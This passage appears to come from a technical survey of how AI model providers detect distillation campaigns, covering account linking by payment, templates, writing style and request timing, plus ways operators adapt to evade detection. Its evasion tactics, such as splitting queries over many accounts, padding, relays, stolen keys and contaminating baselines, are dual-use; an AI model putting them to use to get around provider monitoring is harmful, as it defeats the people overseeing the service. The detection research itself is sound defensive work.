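Templates are harder to match than cards because the software inserts a different problem each time. One common method breaks two prompts into overlapping five-word sequences and calculates the Jaccard similarity of the two sets. Suppose both prompts begin with the same 80-word instruction and continue with different 20-word problems. Each prompt has 96 sequences, of which 76 lie within the instruction, so the similarity is 76 / (96 + 96 − 76) = 0.66. If the problems are 320 words long, the similarity drops to 0.11, although the instruction hasn't changed. The provider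 can avoid this by finding the passages that recur within each account and comparing only those between accounts.

In an invented example, accounts A, B and C belong to a distillation campaign, and D and E belong to an honest tutoring company.

| Account | Card | Address | Software | Template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | X | P |
| B | 1 | 2 | X | P |
| C | 2 | 3 | X | P |
| D | 3 | 3 | X | Q |
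| E | 3 | 4 | X | Q |

A and B share a card, the software and a template, which are three of the five distinct items between them, so their similarity is 3/5 = 0.6. D and E also score 0.6. C shares only the software and template with A, so that pair scores 2/6 = 0.33, and C scores the same with B. But C also scores 0.33 with D, because both use the same software and happen to connect through the same cloud company's address. All other pairs score 1/7, or 0.14.

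With a threshold of 0.5, the provider links A to B and D to E but misses C. With a threshold of 0.3, it finds C but also links C to D, which joins all five accounts into one cluster. If the provider bans the cluster, the tutoring company loses access because of one shared address and a popular piece of software. No threshold works, since the correct links to C and the wrong one have the same score.

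The provider can do better by giving more weight to rare items. Suppose half of all customers use software X, so it gets a weight of 0. Thousands of customers share address 3, so addresses get a weight of 1, while cards and templates get 3. The similarity is now the total weight of the shared items divided by the total weight of all the items:

- A and B: 6/8 = 0.75, and the same for D and E
- A and C: 3/11 = 0.27, and the same for B and C
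- C and D: 1/13 = 0.08

A threshold of 0.2 now separates the campaign from the company. A rule like CopyCatch's would also work, because it requires every member of a group to match the same core items. A, B and C share both software X and template P, but D has only the software.

Both remedies work only if template P is rare. If the template came with a popular open-source tool, C might be a third customer with no connection to either group. The provider has to use its own traffic to estimate how common each item is, so a large undiscovered campaign can make its template look popular.

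### Clio's clusters of conversations

Anthropic gave an early description of finding coordinated accounts through their conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that uses a language model to summarise each conversation, for example by stating the task. The system converts the summaries into embeddings and groups similar ones using k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of k centres. A model then writes a title and description for each cluster.

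Three of the clusters led Anthropic to remove accounts. In one, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together. In another, many accounts used the same complex prompt structure for sexual role-play. In the third, several accounts were reselling access to Claude, as proxy services do.

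Clio compares meanings, so it grouped some prompts that a search for matching text would have missed because their formats varied. An operator who rewords a template for each account could therefore still end up with all the accounts in one cluster. Clio was also cheap to run, at an estimated $48.81 for 100,000 conversations.

But the cluster may also contain many honest customers who want the same thing. Clio recovered the right categories for 94% of nearly 20,000 synthetic conversations, so it can sort conversations by topic, but this test doesn't show that it can tell who is behind an account. Tamkin and colleagues don't report how many suspicious clusters turned out to be innocent. They treat clusters as leads for human investigators, and Anthropic took no automatic action based on a cluster alone.

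The published cases all come from Claude's free and paid chat services. Anthropic also ran Clio on some API traffic for safety investigations, but Tamkin and colleagues report no results from those runs. Topic clusters may be less informative for API traffic, because one company's software can produce thousands of nearly identical conversations.

### Linking accounts by how people write

If accounts share no cards, addresses or templates, a provider might still try to recognise the person from their prompts. *PromptPrint* (Patel, Narayan and Patel, 2026) tested this on 20 English prompts from each of 1,034 users in WildChat. Half the prompts were under 100 characters. The best method picked the right user for 64% of the test prompts, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing.

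That test is much easier than a provider's task, because the right user was always among the candidates. Patel and colleagues also tested whether their methods could tell known users from strangers, and the best AUC was only 0.62. At a threshold that wrongly accepted 1% of strangers, the same method recognised 17% of the genuine prompts. A provider with 100,000 accounts and one seed account faces this second task, since most of the other accounts are unrelated to the seed.

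Counting words and two-word phrases identified 63% of users, compared with 52% for a sentence encoder. Replacing some adjectives and adverbs with synonyms had almost no effect on identification, but rewriting the whole prompt with a paraphrasing model reduced the best method's accuracy to 43%.

It isn't clear how much of this is personal style. Patel and colleagues argue that WildChat's shared and changing network addresses make their results conservative, but repeated templates could inflate them. Tamkin and colleagues found that WildChat contains many requests for image-generation prompts, and someone who pastes in the same instructions every time is easy to recognise by vocabulary. Identifying such users would be better evidence of template matching than of a recognisable personal style. The experiment also took each user's prompts from a single address, so it did not test whether the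 method can link two accounts.

Language models are much better at linking accounts when people write about themselves. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) split the comments of each of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later profile, at least a year apart, and added 5,000 unrelated profiles to the later set. One model summarised the revealing details in each profile, an embedding search found the 15 closest candidates, and a model picked the best one. Another model then compared the proposed matches to rank them by plausibility. At 99% precision, the system correctly linked about a third of the users.

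A second experiment matched LinkedIn profiles to accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, after a model had removed names and other direct identifiers. With about 89,000 candidates, the system found 45% of the matches at 99% precision, while an older method based on listed attributes found 0.1%. All the users had publicly linked their profiles, so they may have been easier to identify than people trying to stay anonymous.

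The main problem for a provider looking for distillers is that this system relies more on what people say about their jobs, interests and lives than on how they write. When Lermen and colleagues gave it only film reviews, it found 48% of users who had discussed at least ten of the same films in both profiles, but only 3% of those with one film in common, both at 90% precision. Prompts from a public collection of mathematics problems contain no such personal details, so the method would probably be better at linking the accounts of ordinary customers than those of an operator working through a dataset.

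An operator can also have a model rewrite the prompts. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) describes conflicting evidence on whether this defeats authorship checks. In one study, GPT-4o's imitations of particular writers did not defeat established methods, but in another, attacks that used open models to disguise an author's style succeeded up to 92% of the time. If a provider relies on style, its results will probably depend heavily on how the operator rewrites the text.

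### Links that are wrong or misleading

Shared network addresses can easily produce wrong links. Cao and colleagues found that most addresses at Facebook had fewer than 100 users a day, but a few had more than 100,000. Even 1,000 accounts sharing an address form 499,500 pairs. SynchroTrap reduces the problem by also requiring the accounts to act at similar times, but this helps less on an API. Two unrelated companies may run software around the clock behind the same cloud address, and if requests within an hour of each other count as a match, nearly all of theirs could match.

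Common software causes similar mistakes. A popular coding tool may send the same long instructions for everyone who uses it, so a simple template matcher would group its users into one pool. The provider can keep a list of templates from well-known tools and ignore them, but it will need to update the list constantly, and it will miss the shared template if an operator uses one of those tools.

Correctly linked accounts can also belong to people who did nothing wrong. In 17 of the 22 clusters that Facebook examined for CopyCatch, the Likes came from malware, malicious browser extensions, stolen credentials or social engineering rather than from fake accounts. The account owners were victims, like a company whose key has been stolen and used by a proxy. SynchroTrap allowed for this by cancelling only the actions that matched those of other accounts in the cluster. A provider could similarly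 block the suspicious requests and ask the company to replace its key instead of banning the company.

Proxy services cause a different problem, because one pool can serve several laboratories, as Anthropic found with Alibaba's pool. Suppose a pool sends 100,000 requests a day, of which 60,000 come from one laboratory, 30,000 from another and 10,000 from students who can't buy access directly. A provider that attributes all of them to the first laboratory overstates that laboratory's traffic by two-thirds, misses the second laboratory and counts the students as distillers.

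To avoid this, the provider has to group requests by template as well as grouping accounts. A laboratory's template can also show that it is using a second proxy, even when the two proxies' accounts share no cards or addresses. The provider should report requests without a distinctive template as unattributed instead of assigning them to the largest customer it has identified.

### The privacy cost

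Linking accounts by text means examining the conversations of many people who have done nothing wrong. Someone might use one account for work and another to ask about an illness, and a successful match would connect the two. A shared card can reveal the same connection, but the customer supplied the card for billing, and the provider can compare cards without analysing any conversations. Patel and colleagues warn that users can be identified through their prompts without knowing it.

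Anthropic's safety investigations with Clio skip two privacy protections that it uses when studying general usage. In general studies, Clio discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any cluster whose summary contains private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which examines how private information could leak from Clio's output, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum. In safety investigations, authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts, because they couldn't otherwise act against a coordinated group. Anthropic restricts access to these results and excludes some customers, including trusted organisations with agreements not to retain their data.

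A provider can intrude less by starting with a seed account and comparing payment records and metadata before any text. It can then look for templates, which usually come from software, and compare people's own writing only among accounts that other evidence already links. This would miss some relays, because independent users' prompts may not share a template. But matching the writing in those prompts would identify the users who wrote them more readily than the relay's operator.

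## Experiments that link accounts by request timing

A provider can also link accounts without reading any text, by using when requests arrive and answers finish. These times depend on the software that sends the requests, so they can connect accounts that share no card, address or template. Khilar tested this in the November 2026 paper on dispatchers, the programs that choose a key for each request. Each account in the experiments has one key, so linking keys also links accounts.

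### Why the keys take turns

Software that collects training data usually runs a fixed number of workers, each of which waits for a complete answer before sending another request. Eight workers sharing 40 keys therefore never have more than eight requests in flight (sent but not yet fully answered), so at least 32 keys are idle at any moment. An idle key becomes busy only when a worker has finished its previous request, usually on a different key. The keys therefore take turns, unlike those of 40 unrelated customers, who can send requests without waiting for one another. SynchroTrap, by contrast, looked for Facebook accounts that acted at the same time.

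Different dispatchers leave different patterns.

| Dispatcher | How it chooses a key | Pattern in the timing |
|---|---|---|
| Shared counter | All workers take the next key from one list, and start again at the end | Keys take turns, and neighbours in the list are busy at overlapping times |
| Separate counters | Each worker goes through the list on its own | Keys take turns, and the same key usually follows a given key |
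| Shuffle | At random for each request | Keys take turns in no particular order |
| Held keys | Each worker keeps a key for a while, then moves on | Keys take turns, but only over periods longer than the hold |
| Fixed assignment | Each worker always uses the same key | None, since every key looks like one steady customer |
| Relay | Forwards users' requests as they arrive, on keys chosen in order or at random | Keys chosen in order leave the overlap between neighbours, and keys chosen at random can leave nothing |

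Honest developers use the same dispatchers. LiteLLM is a tool that spreads requests over several models or accounts. Its *Router* documentation describes a default setting that picks among them at random unless the developer has set rates or weights, and another that picks the one with the fewest ongoing calls. New API, a gateway that passes many users' requests on to model providers, can go through a list of keys in order or choose among them at random.

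### The occupancy ratio

Khilar measures turn-taking with the occupancy ratio, R. If Xᵢ is the number of requests in flight on key i, and N is the total for all M keys, then

R = Var(N) / [Var(X₁) + Var(X₂) + … + Var(X_M)]

where Var is the variance, a measure of how much a number fluctuates over time. If the keys are independent, the variance of the total equals the sum of the separate variances, so R is 1. If the keys take turns, one becomes busy as another falls idle, the total stays steady and R is below 1. If they tend to be busy at the same moments, R is above 1, which Khilar calls bunching.

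In the ideal case, eight workers are always busy and spread their requests randomly across 40 keys. The total number of requests in progress is always 8, so its variance is 0. The number on any one key still changes, with a variance of 8 × (1/40) × (39/40) = 0.195, and the 40 variances add up to 7.8. So R = 0 / 7.8 = 0.

Real workers pause between requests. If each worker has a request in flight for a share p of the time, independently of the others, the ratio for a shuffle is

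R = (1 − p) / (1 − p/M)

With p = 0.8 and M = 40, R is 0.2 / 0.98, or about 0.20. In one of Khilar's live tests, eight workers shuffling 40 keys had an R of 0.075, while random groups of 40 simulated people averaged 1.00, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

Khilar also calculates R after dividing the record into short blocks, such as 20 seconds, and subtracting each block's average. This removes slow changes in demand, and comparing different block lengths shows roughly how long the workers hold each key. A busy server slows all the answers at once, which can make unrelated keys look busy together. This can only raise R, so it doesn't make unrelated customers appear to take turns.

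### Counting the workers

Timing also gives a rough estimate of the number of workers behind a pool. By Little's law, a standard result about queues, the average number of things in a system equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time each spends there. If a pool sends two requests a second and each request takes a worker four seconds, three for the answer and one for a pause, the pool has 2 × 4 = 8 workers.

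The provider can measure the length of the answers directly. To estimate the pause, it looks for extra requests that start shortly after answers end, because many of them come from workers that have just finished. In two of the live tests, 13 of the 14 estimates for pools of always-busy workers were within 0.4 of the true number. The exception was an estimate of 9.1 for eight workers whose software added random pauses of up to six seconds. The method is less reliable for software that sends each request on two keys and keeps the first answer, and it estimated 9.2 workers for one such pool of six.

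The number of workers limits how much the pool can collect, however many accounts it has. Eight workers that each take four seconds per request can complete at most 172,800 exchanges a day.

### The ring left by a shared counter

Suppose the eight workers share a counter and still send two requests a second over 40 keys. The counter comes back to each key every 20 seconds, and if every answer takes three seconds, each key is busy 15% of the time. The next key in the list starts half a second later, so the two are busy together for 2.5 seconds in every 20, or 12.5% of the time. Independent keys with the same load would overlap only 0.15² = 2.25% of the time. The correlation between the neighbours is therefore

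(0.125 − 0.0225) / (0.15 × 0.85) = 0.80

The correlation falls to 0.41 for keys three places apart and to −0.18 for keys six or more places apart, which are never busy at the same time. The pattern forms a ring because the first key follows the last.

The provider can recover the order of the keys without the operator's list by using the correlations between all pairs of keys. The two leading eigenvectors of the table of correlations place each key at an angle on a circle, and their eigenvalues measure the strength of the ring. When Khilar predicted the correlations in three live pools from the length of the answers and the delay between visits, the typical error was 0.015–0.020. An investigator who knows the order could predict which key the software will use after a ban.

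To check that a ring isn't a coincidence, Khilar shifts each key's record by a different random amount and measures the ring again, about 40 times. The shifts preserve each key's timing pattern but remove any connection between keys. The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the real ring exceeds the shifted versions, and Khilar raises an alarm when it is above 6.

A relay that uses its keys in order also leaves a ring, although its R is close to 1 because it doesn't wait for one answer before forwarding the next request. Being able to detect this ring gives timing tests an advantage over classifiers that read a relay's prompts. But if a relay forwards requests at random moments on random keys, its traffic has the same statistical pattern as that of independent customers, and no timing test can separate them. The same is true of a campaign that gives each worker its own key.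 These arrangements may slow extraction.

### Tests on live servers

Khilar set the classifier's thresholds in simulation and then tested it on live servers. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters answered requests from 400 simulated people, each with one key, and from pools that used different dispatchers. Most pools had 40 keys. A gateway in front of the model recorded the request times. Each test lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

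The classifier first checks for a ring, then for keys that always follow one another, and then for an unusually low or high R. With short answers and a lightly loaded server, it identified all 12 groups correctly, including the groups of ordinary users and the fixed assignments that should have shown no pattern. When Khilar overloaded the server and used realistic answer lengths, the classifier identified 11 of the 12 correctly. It mislabelled a relay with random keys as bunched because the server had slowed all the answers together.

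The last live test had two copies of the model, a limit of 15 requests a minute per key, and five dispatchers that Khilar hadn't used when setting the thresholds. The classifier flagged all five. This is encouraging, but Khilar wrote all the campaign software, and five dispatchers are a small sample.

The limits on each key provided another signal. When the server refused a request because a key had used up its quota, another key in the same pool often became active within 0.3 seconds. Workers with fixed keys retried their own key instead. The provider knows exactly when it refused each request, so it can look for these switches between keys without knowing how the dispatcher works.

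### Expanding from seed accounts

Timing is most useful when the provider already has seed accounts from payment records, metadata or a classifier. It can then rank the other accounts by how well their activity fits the seeds' activity. If three of a pool's eight workers are on the seed keys, only five can be on the others, so a key that tends to be busy while the seeds are idle gets a high score. Khilar also scores keys that start just after a seed's answer ends, finish just before a seed starts, or are busy at the same time as the seeds.

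The best score depends on the dispatcher, which the provider doesn't know in advance. The method therefore hides one seed at a time, ranks it among the other keys under each score, and chooses the score that ranks the hidden seeds highest.

The results below come from the test with two copies of the model and 742 keys. The method had 20 minutes of data and started with 20% of each pool, a realistic share because Khilar's content test identified 12–31% of a campaign's accounts when it raised an alarm.

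| Pool | AUC |
|---|---|
| Honest company, shuffle | 1.00 |
| Each request on two keys | 0.98 |
| Shuffle | 0.92–0.95 |
| Key chosen by the task's identifier | 0.94 |
| Change of key after a refusal | 0.79–0.81 |
| Shared counter | 0.72 |
| Key held for 60 seconds | 0.64–0.74 |

The paper's main result, an AUC of 0.92–1.00, thus applies only to the first four rows. A shared counter does worse because each key is correlated mainly with its neighbours, so a seed gives little information about a key on the other side of the ring. In an earlier test, the method reached 0.90 for separate counters and 0.76 for a dispatcher that chose the least busy key. It did no better than chance for agents that used one key for each long task.

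Even with a high AUC, an investigator would have many unrelated keys to rule out. At an AUC of 0.95, an average of 5% of the unrelated keys rank above a campaign key. That would be about 35 keys in this test, but about 5,000 at a provider with 100,000 accounts. Many campaign keys may rank much higher than the average one. In the earlier test, among 703 keys, Khilar took as many top-ranked keys as there were keys left in the pool. The share that belonged to the pool was 72% for the shuffle, 59% for separate counters and 29% for the least-busy dispatcher. A provider would need to check the ranking against payment records, templates or a classifier's flags before banning anyone.

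With ten minutes of data, the method reached an AUC of 0.82–0.98 for the first four kinds of pool in the table. A provider could therefore use it to find more of a campaign before banning the seed accounts and alerting the operator. In the earlier test, mistakes among the seeds lowered the AUC only moderately, by 0.05–0.15 when half the keys were unrelated.

### Three hours of production traffic

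Most public chat records don't show when a request started and when its answer ended. Khilar had to estimate the start times in WildChat, for instance, and R then fell below 0.85 for about 30% of ordinary groups observed for an hour. But in August 2026, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues released a year of records from Chutes, a platform that runs open models, with *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026). The records cover 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users and give both times for each request.

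Khilar used three separate hours of traffic, each with between 1,611 and 3,069 active accounts. Khilar adjusted the method on the first hour, then froze the code and ran it once on each of the other two. Nobody has labelled any campaigns in the records, so Khilar added 11 simulated pools, with answer lengths taken from the same hour's traffic.

The classifier identified 10 of the 11 pools in every hour. It misclassified the other, which held each key for 60 seconds, as a shuffle. It found no pattern in 199 or 200 of 200 random groups of lightly used accounts, and in 192–199 of 200 groups of busier ones. Expansion from 20% of the accounts reached an AUC of 0.94–1.00 within 20 minutes for the same four kinds of pool. These results are the strongest evidence for the method, because real traffic is far more varied than traffic from 400 simulated people.

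Nixon and colleagues found that demand and the mix of models changed considerably over the year, so three hours of traffic still can't represent the whole year. The ten largest accounts also sent 77–87% of the requests in each hour, which may not be typical of traffic at Anthropic or OpenAI.

Khilar's analysis left out accounts with fewer than 10 requests in the hour. On the peak day of Alibaba's later campaign, the average account sent about 35 requests an hour and would have qualified, but the average account in its earlier campaign sent only about one. Accounts in Moonshot's relay handled even fewer relayed requests. The provider could collect more requests from such accounts by watching them for longer, but Khilar didn't test whether the patterns remain clear at these low rates.

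### Searching without seeds

If a provider has no seed accounts, it can look for rings among all its keys. The difficulty is that unrelated keys also show small correlations by chance, and a table with more keys contains more of this noise. Khilar estimates the observation time needed as

T = κ² × N × τ / θ²

where N is now the number of keys on the whole platform and θ is the strength of the ring, measured by its largest eigenvalue. τ is roughly how long a key's activity stays correlated with its own past, and κ is a correction for differences between keys. Twice as many keys take twice as long to search, while a ring twice as strong takes a quarter of the time.

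In simulation, κ was about 1.9, and in one of the live tests τ was 1.56 seconds. For a strong ring, with θ = 6.8, among 100,000 keys, the formula gives

1.9² × 100,000 × 1.56 / 6.8² ≈ 12,200 seconds

or about 3.4 hours. The search worked well at the much smaller scale of the live tests. In the final one, it recovered all 40 keys of a shared counter in the right order and selected none of the simulated people.

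The search was supposed to find a ring added to the Chutes data among all the accounts within the hour, but it failed in all three hours. Khilar raised κ to 3.2 after the first hour and concluded that searches on production traffic take about 2.8 times as long. But τ was also higher, at 5.3 seconds, and with both changes the strong ring among 100,000 keys would take about 33 hours to find instead of 3.4. The simulated rings had a θ of only about 2.7, so finding them would have taken about six hours even among 3,000 accounts. An operator whose accounts last less than a day would probably be gone before the search finished.

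The same search did find a group of real accounts in the first hour, because its ring was much stronger. The 46 accounts each completed 183 to 191 requests, almost all to one model. If a dispatcher had picked accounts at random, their request counts would typically have differed from the average by about 14. A shared counter gives every account the same number of requests, to within one. The classifier labelled the group a relay that used its accounts in order.

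Khilar found a second relay, of 56 accounts, in the third hour. The planned search missed it, and Khilar found it only by repeating the search on the 867 busier accounts after seeing the first results. The second relay is therefore weaker evidence that the search method works, but its accounts' request counts (167 to 175) were again much too even for an account to have been chosen at random for each request. Both relays match the way New API goes through a list of keys. Nobody outside Chutes knows who ran them or whether they broke any rules.

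Khilar also tried a simpler search that links two keys if requests on one repeatedly start within a second after answers end on the other. This failed on production traffic because the largest accounts finish a request every few milliseconds, so requests on almost any other key will sometimes start just after one of those answers by chance. As a result, the search joined unrelated accounts into one group.

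### Delaying answers at random

The provider can test a suspected link between keys by delaying some of its answers. For each request on the suspected keys, it secretly chooses at random whether to delay the end of the answer by a fraction of a second. If the same worker waits for that answer before sending its next request on another key, a delayed answer will make the next request late too. A delay on one customer's key doesn't affect when an unrelated customer sends requests.

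Suppose an answer is delayed by 150 milliseconds, and half the requests that start on other suspected keys in the next second come from the worker that was waiting for it. The average start then moves by about 75 milliseconds. This shift is small compared with the ordinary variation in start times, but becomes clear over many requests. With one unrelated start a second, Khilar's formula implies that about 470 answers would give a z-score of 4.

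To judge the result, the provider randomly reassigns the "delayed" and "normal" labels many times and counts how often this produces a difference at least as large. Because the original choices were random, this gives an exact probability without assumptions about normal traffic. The provider must choose the suspected keys before it starts the delays.

In two live tests, pools that moved to a new key for each request reacted clearly to delays of 150 milliseconds, with z-scores of 12.6–17.6. None of the 50 groups of simulated people in either test had a result below p = 0.01. The test found no link between keys for the least-busy dispatcher, because about 85% of the follow-up requests returned to the same key. It also failed when the client's software added random pauses of several seconds.

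A client can notice the delay if the provider holds back only the last piece of the answer. The usual gap between pieces was 24–27 milliseconds, so a final gap of 150 milliseconds let a client tell delayed answers from normal ones perfectly. When Khilar spread the delay over the whole answer, the client could barely tell them apart (AUC 0.55). The test still worked for pools that changed keys on every request without adding pauses.

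The delay slows each request only slightly for honest users. About half of the answers are late, and the average added wait was 76 milliseconds. On the overloaded server, the median answer time rose from 5.69 to 5.76 seconds, or 1.2%. A person reading the answer would hardly notice a delay at the end, since nearly all the text is already on the screen. Software that needs the complete answer waits the full 150 milliseconds longer whenever an answer is late. A coding agent that makes 200 calls one after another would take about 15 seconds longer, and its developer would not know why. Khilar therefore recommends using the delay only on keys already under suspicion.

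In the earlier paper on query monitoring, Khilar simulated a harsher experiment, in which the provider limits a suspected group's traffic during randomly chosen periods and checks whether the work moves to other accounts. This caught every campaign that reassigned its work, but in 82–98% of runs it also flagged honest teams whose software switched accounts automatically. Twelve one-week periods would take about three months. The random delay gives an answer much sooner and disrupts customers far less.

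### The predictions that failed

Khilar wrote down 68 predictions before running the experiments, and 52 of them held. Writing them down first makes the successes more convincing, because it is harder to change the method until it works and then report only the final version. Khilar scored some predictions separately for different tests or hours, so the total counts them more than once.

Nine of the 16 failures concern the search without seeds. In the live tests, the search missed some rings or parts of them and linked a few simulated people to campaign keys. In the two production hours held back for the final test, it found neither of the added rings, and the original estimate of the observation time was wrong for both hours. All the predictions about expansion from seeds held.

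Two other failures concern false alarms on production traffic. In the last hour, 4% of random groups of busy accounts exceeded the alarm threshold of 6, although Khilar had predicted at most 1%. Some of these groups contained members of the real 56-account relay, but their presence didn't explain all the alarms. A provider would need to set the threshold from its own past traffic.

On the overloaded server, the counters took 28–58 seconds to go round their lists. Khilar expected rings this slow to disappear when the analysis used 20-second blocks, but they were at least as clear as before, because the pattern comes from overlapping answers on neighbouring keys and doesn't depend on how long a full round takes.

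Outside the production study, 42 of the 52 predictions held, compared with 10 of the 16 on the final production hours. The simulated customers were probably too simple, so the live-server results likely overstate how well the methods would work at a large provider.

### Why an honest company looks the same

Khilar included a simulated honest company that spread one queue of work over ten of its own keys. It had four workers and used LiteLLM's shuffle, like one of the campaigns. In the first test of the fixed classifier, the company's R was 0.097 and that campaign's was 0.096. The company also reacted to the random delays, with a z-score of 12.6, compared with 14.2 for that campaign.

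Better statistics won't solve this problem, because both sets of keys really do share a dispatcher. The timestamps show how the software distributes requests, but they don't show whether the customer saves the answers to train a rival model.

If the company registered all ten keys under its own name, the provider already knows they belong together and can leave them out of the search. The harder cases are honest services that use several accounts with no declared connection, such as resellers, aggregators and teams that share keys. Gateways also make it normal for many customers to share a key. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) examined five open-source gateways in *KeyPooling* and found that none assigned each customer a separate provider key by default. Linking the keys behind such a gateway identifies the gateway but not the customer.

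Honest pools could easily outnumber campaigns. If a search finds every campaign and ten honest pools for each one, only 1 in 11 of the groups it reports will be a campaign. In each hour of the Chutes data, Khilar found one group of real accounts that rotated requests, though two of these groups appeared only in the later search of busier accounts. At the same rate, a provider with 100,000 active accounts would have about 40 such groups in an hour. The number might be lower at a provider that checks its customers' identities, but nobody has published a figure for one.

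Starting from seeds avoids much of this problem, provided that the seeds are part of a campaign. Khilar recommends using the ranking to guide an investigation rather than to ban accounts automatically. If a classifier wrongly flags two of the honest company's ten keys, expansion will put the other eight at the top of the list, and a provider that banned accounts based on the ranking would cut off the whole company.

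## Limits against attackers who adapt

Most published tests evaluate a fixed detector on a campaign that doesn't react to it. A real operator can change the number of accounts, how fast each sends requests, what the prompts contain and how the requests are routed. The provider chooses which signals to collect, how much evidence to require before acting, and what action to take. The operator gets better feedback, because each response usually shows whether a request got through, while the provider rarely learns which extraction requests it missed.

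Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, tested a detector of malicious sessions on a simulated model platform. Its precision, averaged over all levels of recall, was 0.993 when measured against the simulation's true labels, but 0.313 when measured against the late and partly wrong labels that a provider's safety team would have. These figures depend on how Lee built the simulation, but any provider that treats its own past bans as the truth will count every attacker who evaded detection as a legitimate customer.

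### Splitting the queries

Khilar models a monitor that watches one key at a time. If each campaign query differs from normal traffic by ε standard deviations on average, the evidence against a key that has carried v queries is

z = ε√v

Suppose an operator wants 100,000 answers and ε is 0.2. The provider flags an account when z reaches 4, a threshold that about 3 in 100,000 legitimate accounts would reach by chance.

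| Accounts | Queries on each | z for one account | z for all of them together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 20 | 63 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 6.3 | 63 |
| 250 | 400 | 4.0 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 2.0 | 63 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.6 | 63 |

With more than 250 accounts, the average account stays below the threshold. The last column doesn't change, because the operator sends the same 100,000 queries however many accounts they use.

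The provider gets a z of 63 only if it knows which accounts to combine. If it combines all accounts, including 100,000 legitimate ones with 100 queries each, z falls to 6.3. That is still above the threshold, but it reflects a shift of only 0.002 standard deviations in the average query, and an ordinary change in what customers ask about would cause a much larger shift. Linking only some of the accounts still helps a great deal. If a shared payment card connects just 50 of the 1,000 accounts in the fourth row, their 5,000 queries give a z of 14.

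### How operators have reacted

The clearest case of an operator learning from a provider's responses is a trial of over twelve thousand requests that Anthropic attributes to an unnamed laboratory. Claude's safeguards rejected the vast majority, but the laboratory built a larger campaign on the techniques that worked. The average success rate is therefore a poor measure of how much such an operator can collect, because the operator may need only one success that it can repeat. OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded in 0.2% of attempts against the company's newest safeguards, and at that rate twelve thousand attempts would produce about 24 successes.

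Alibaba adapted its routing by quickly moving to a second account pool after a ban, which suggests that it had spare accounts ready. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe automated failover, in which software switches to another route when a provider blocks the current one. They also describe quality checks for signs of countermeasures, such as altered answers. Moonshot and DeepSeek got around the protection of hidden traces by replaying thinking signatures across sessions.

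Even when a detector is fast, banning the operator only stops further collection, and the operator keeps the exchanges already saved. In the query-monitoring experiments, Khilar calculated how much a student had already learned when the provider first noticed the campaign. A campaign that used a public mathematics dataset typically set off an alarm in its first week, after about 1,640 queries. By then the student had gained 8.8 percentage points on GSM8K, compared with 15.9 from 10,000 queries. A stricter rule, which kept the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 1%, took three weeks, by which time the student had gained 12.7 points.

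### What each change hides

| Operator's change | Signal that weakens | Signal that remains | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accounts with fewer queries each | Limits and tests on single accounts | Combined evidence from linked accounts | More identities, cards and keys |
| Padding with ordinary prompts | Query statistics | Classifier flags on the other requests, shared attributes, timing | Queries that teach the student little |
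| Relaying real users | Query statistics, and the classifier until somebody tries to extract the trace | Shared attributes, reused signatures, timing if keys take turns in order | Needs customers, and gives little control over the prompts |
| Stolen legitimate keys | Links through sign-up and payment | Departures from the owner's usual traffic, timing | A steady supply of keys |
| One fixed key per worker | Timing | Content on each key, shared attributes | 39–45% of throughput in the worst case tested, little or none in the best |
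| Several providers | Each provider's view of the whole campaign | Evidence within each provider, shared indicators | More software and accounts to maintain |
| Purchased transcripts | All signals from the laboratory's own requests | Evidence against the seller, marks in the text | The purchase price, and usually no raw traces |

Padding mainly buys time. For a campaign that continues week after week, Khilar shows that the best possible test needs an average of about

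ln(1/α) / D

weeks to detect it, where α is the accepted false-alarm rate and D measures how much a campaign week differs from an ordinary one. With α at 1%, a D of 2.3 gives two weeks, and a D of 0.23 gives twenty. A delay of twenty weeks may be as good as invisibility for an operator who needs the data for the next model.

An operator who wanted to stay hidden indefinitely could collect very little. Khilar calculates that over n queries, a campaign can add only about √(2p(1−p) × n × ln(1/α)) useful queries to those expected from ordinary users, where p is the useful share of normal traffic. In the WildChat data, 1.48% of queries were on the mathematics that the simulated operator wanted. At 1,640 queries a week, twelve weeks of normal traffic would include about 290 of these, and the operator could add about 51. This limit assumes a perfect monitor that already knows which accounts to watch,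 so it is a best case for the provider.

The most serious weakness in Khilar's query tests is that a slowly growing campaign can contaminate the baseline of past traffic. If the threshold is the 99th percentile of 1,000 past scores, eleven contaminated scores are enough to raise it to the campaign's level. Gradual growth cut the detection rate of the most robust test from 98% to 32%, and the rates of two other tests to 2% and 0%.

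Khilar recommends keeping old copies of the baseline for comparison. But old baselines go out of date. In the same data, thresholds fixed on early weeks raised false alarms in 12% of later weeks instead of the intended 1%. A provider would have to investigate whenever the old and new thresholds give different results, since either a campaign or a legitimate change in demand could be the cause.

Relays are even harder to detect with query statistics. Khilar's proof that no test can separate identical traffic applies only if the relay's accounts look like individual users, which they may not. One account might carry several people's unrelated conversations at once, or only the requests that the laboratory considers valuable. Nobody has published a test of either possibility. The attribute graph has a better chance of detecting relays, because the relay still has to obtain and pay for its accounts.

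A stolen key makes much of the attribute graph useless, because the name, card and sign-up history belong to a genuine customer. The owner's requests also make the campaign's harder to detect. With ε at 0.2 again, 200 campaign queries on an empty account give a z of 2.8, but mixed with 1,000 of the owner's queries, they give only 1.2. The provider can compare the account's traffic with the owner's past traffic, and a new network address or client program may stand out. Timing can help too, as Khilar points out, since keys that an operator stole separately may still share a dispatcher.

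Splitting queries among several providers weakens the statistical evidence at each one, but the evidence can remain strong. If the operator in the first example divides the 100,000 queries equally among three providers, each can still reach a z of 37 by combining the right accounts. Each provider mostly loses information about the operator's activity elsewhere. A card that paid for ten accounts across three companies may appear only three or four times at each, and an operator who disappears after a ban may have moved to a competitor.

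### The price of avoiding timing analysis

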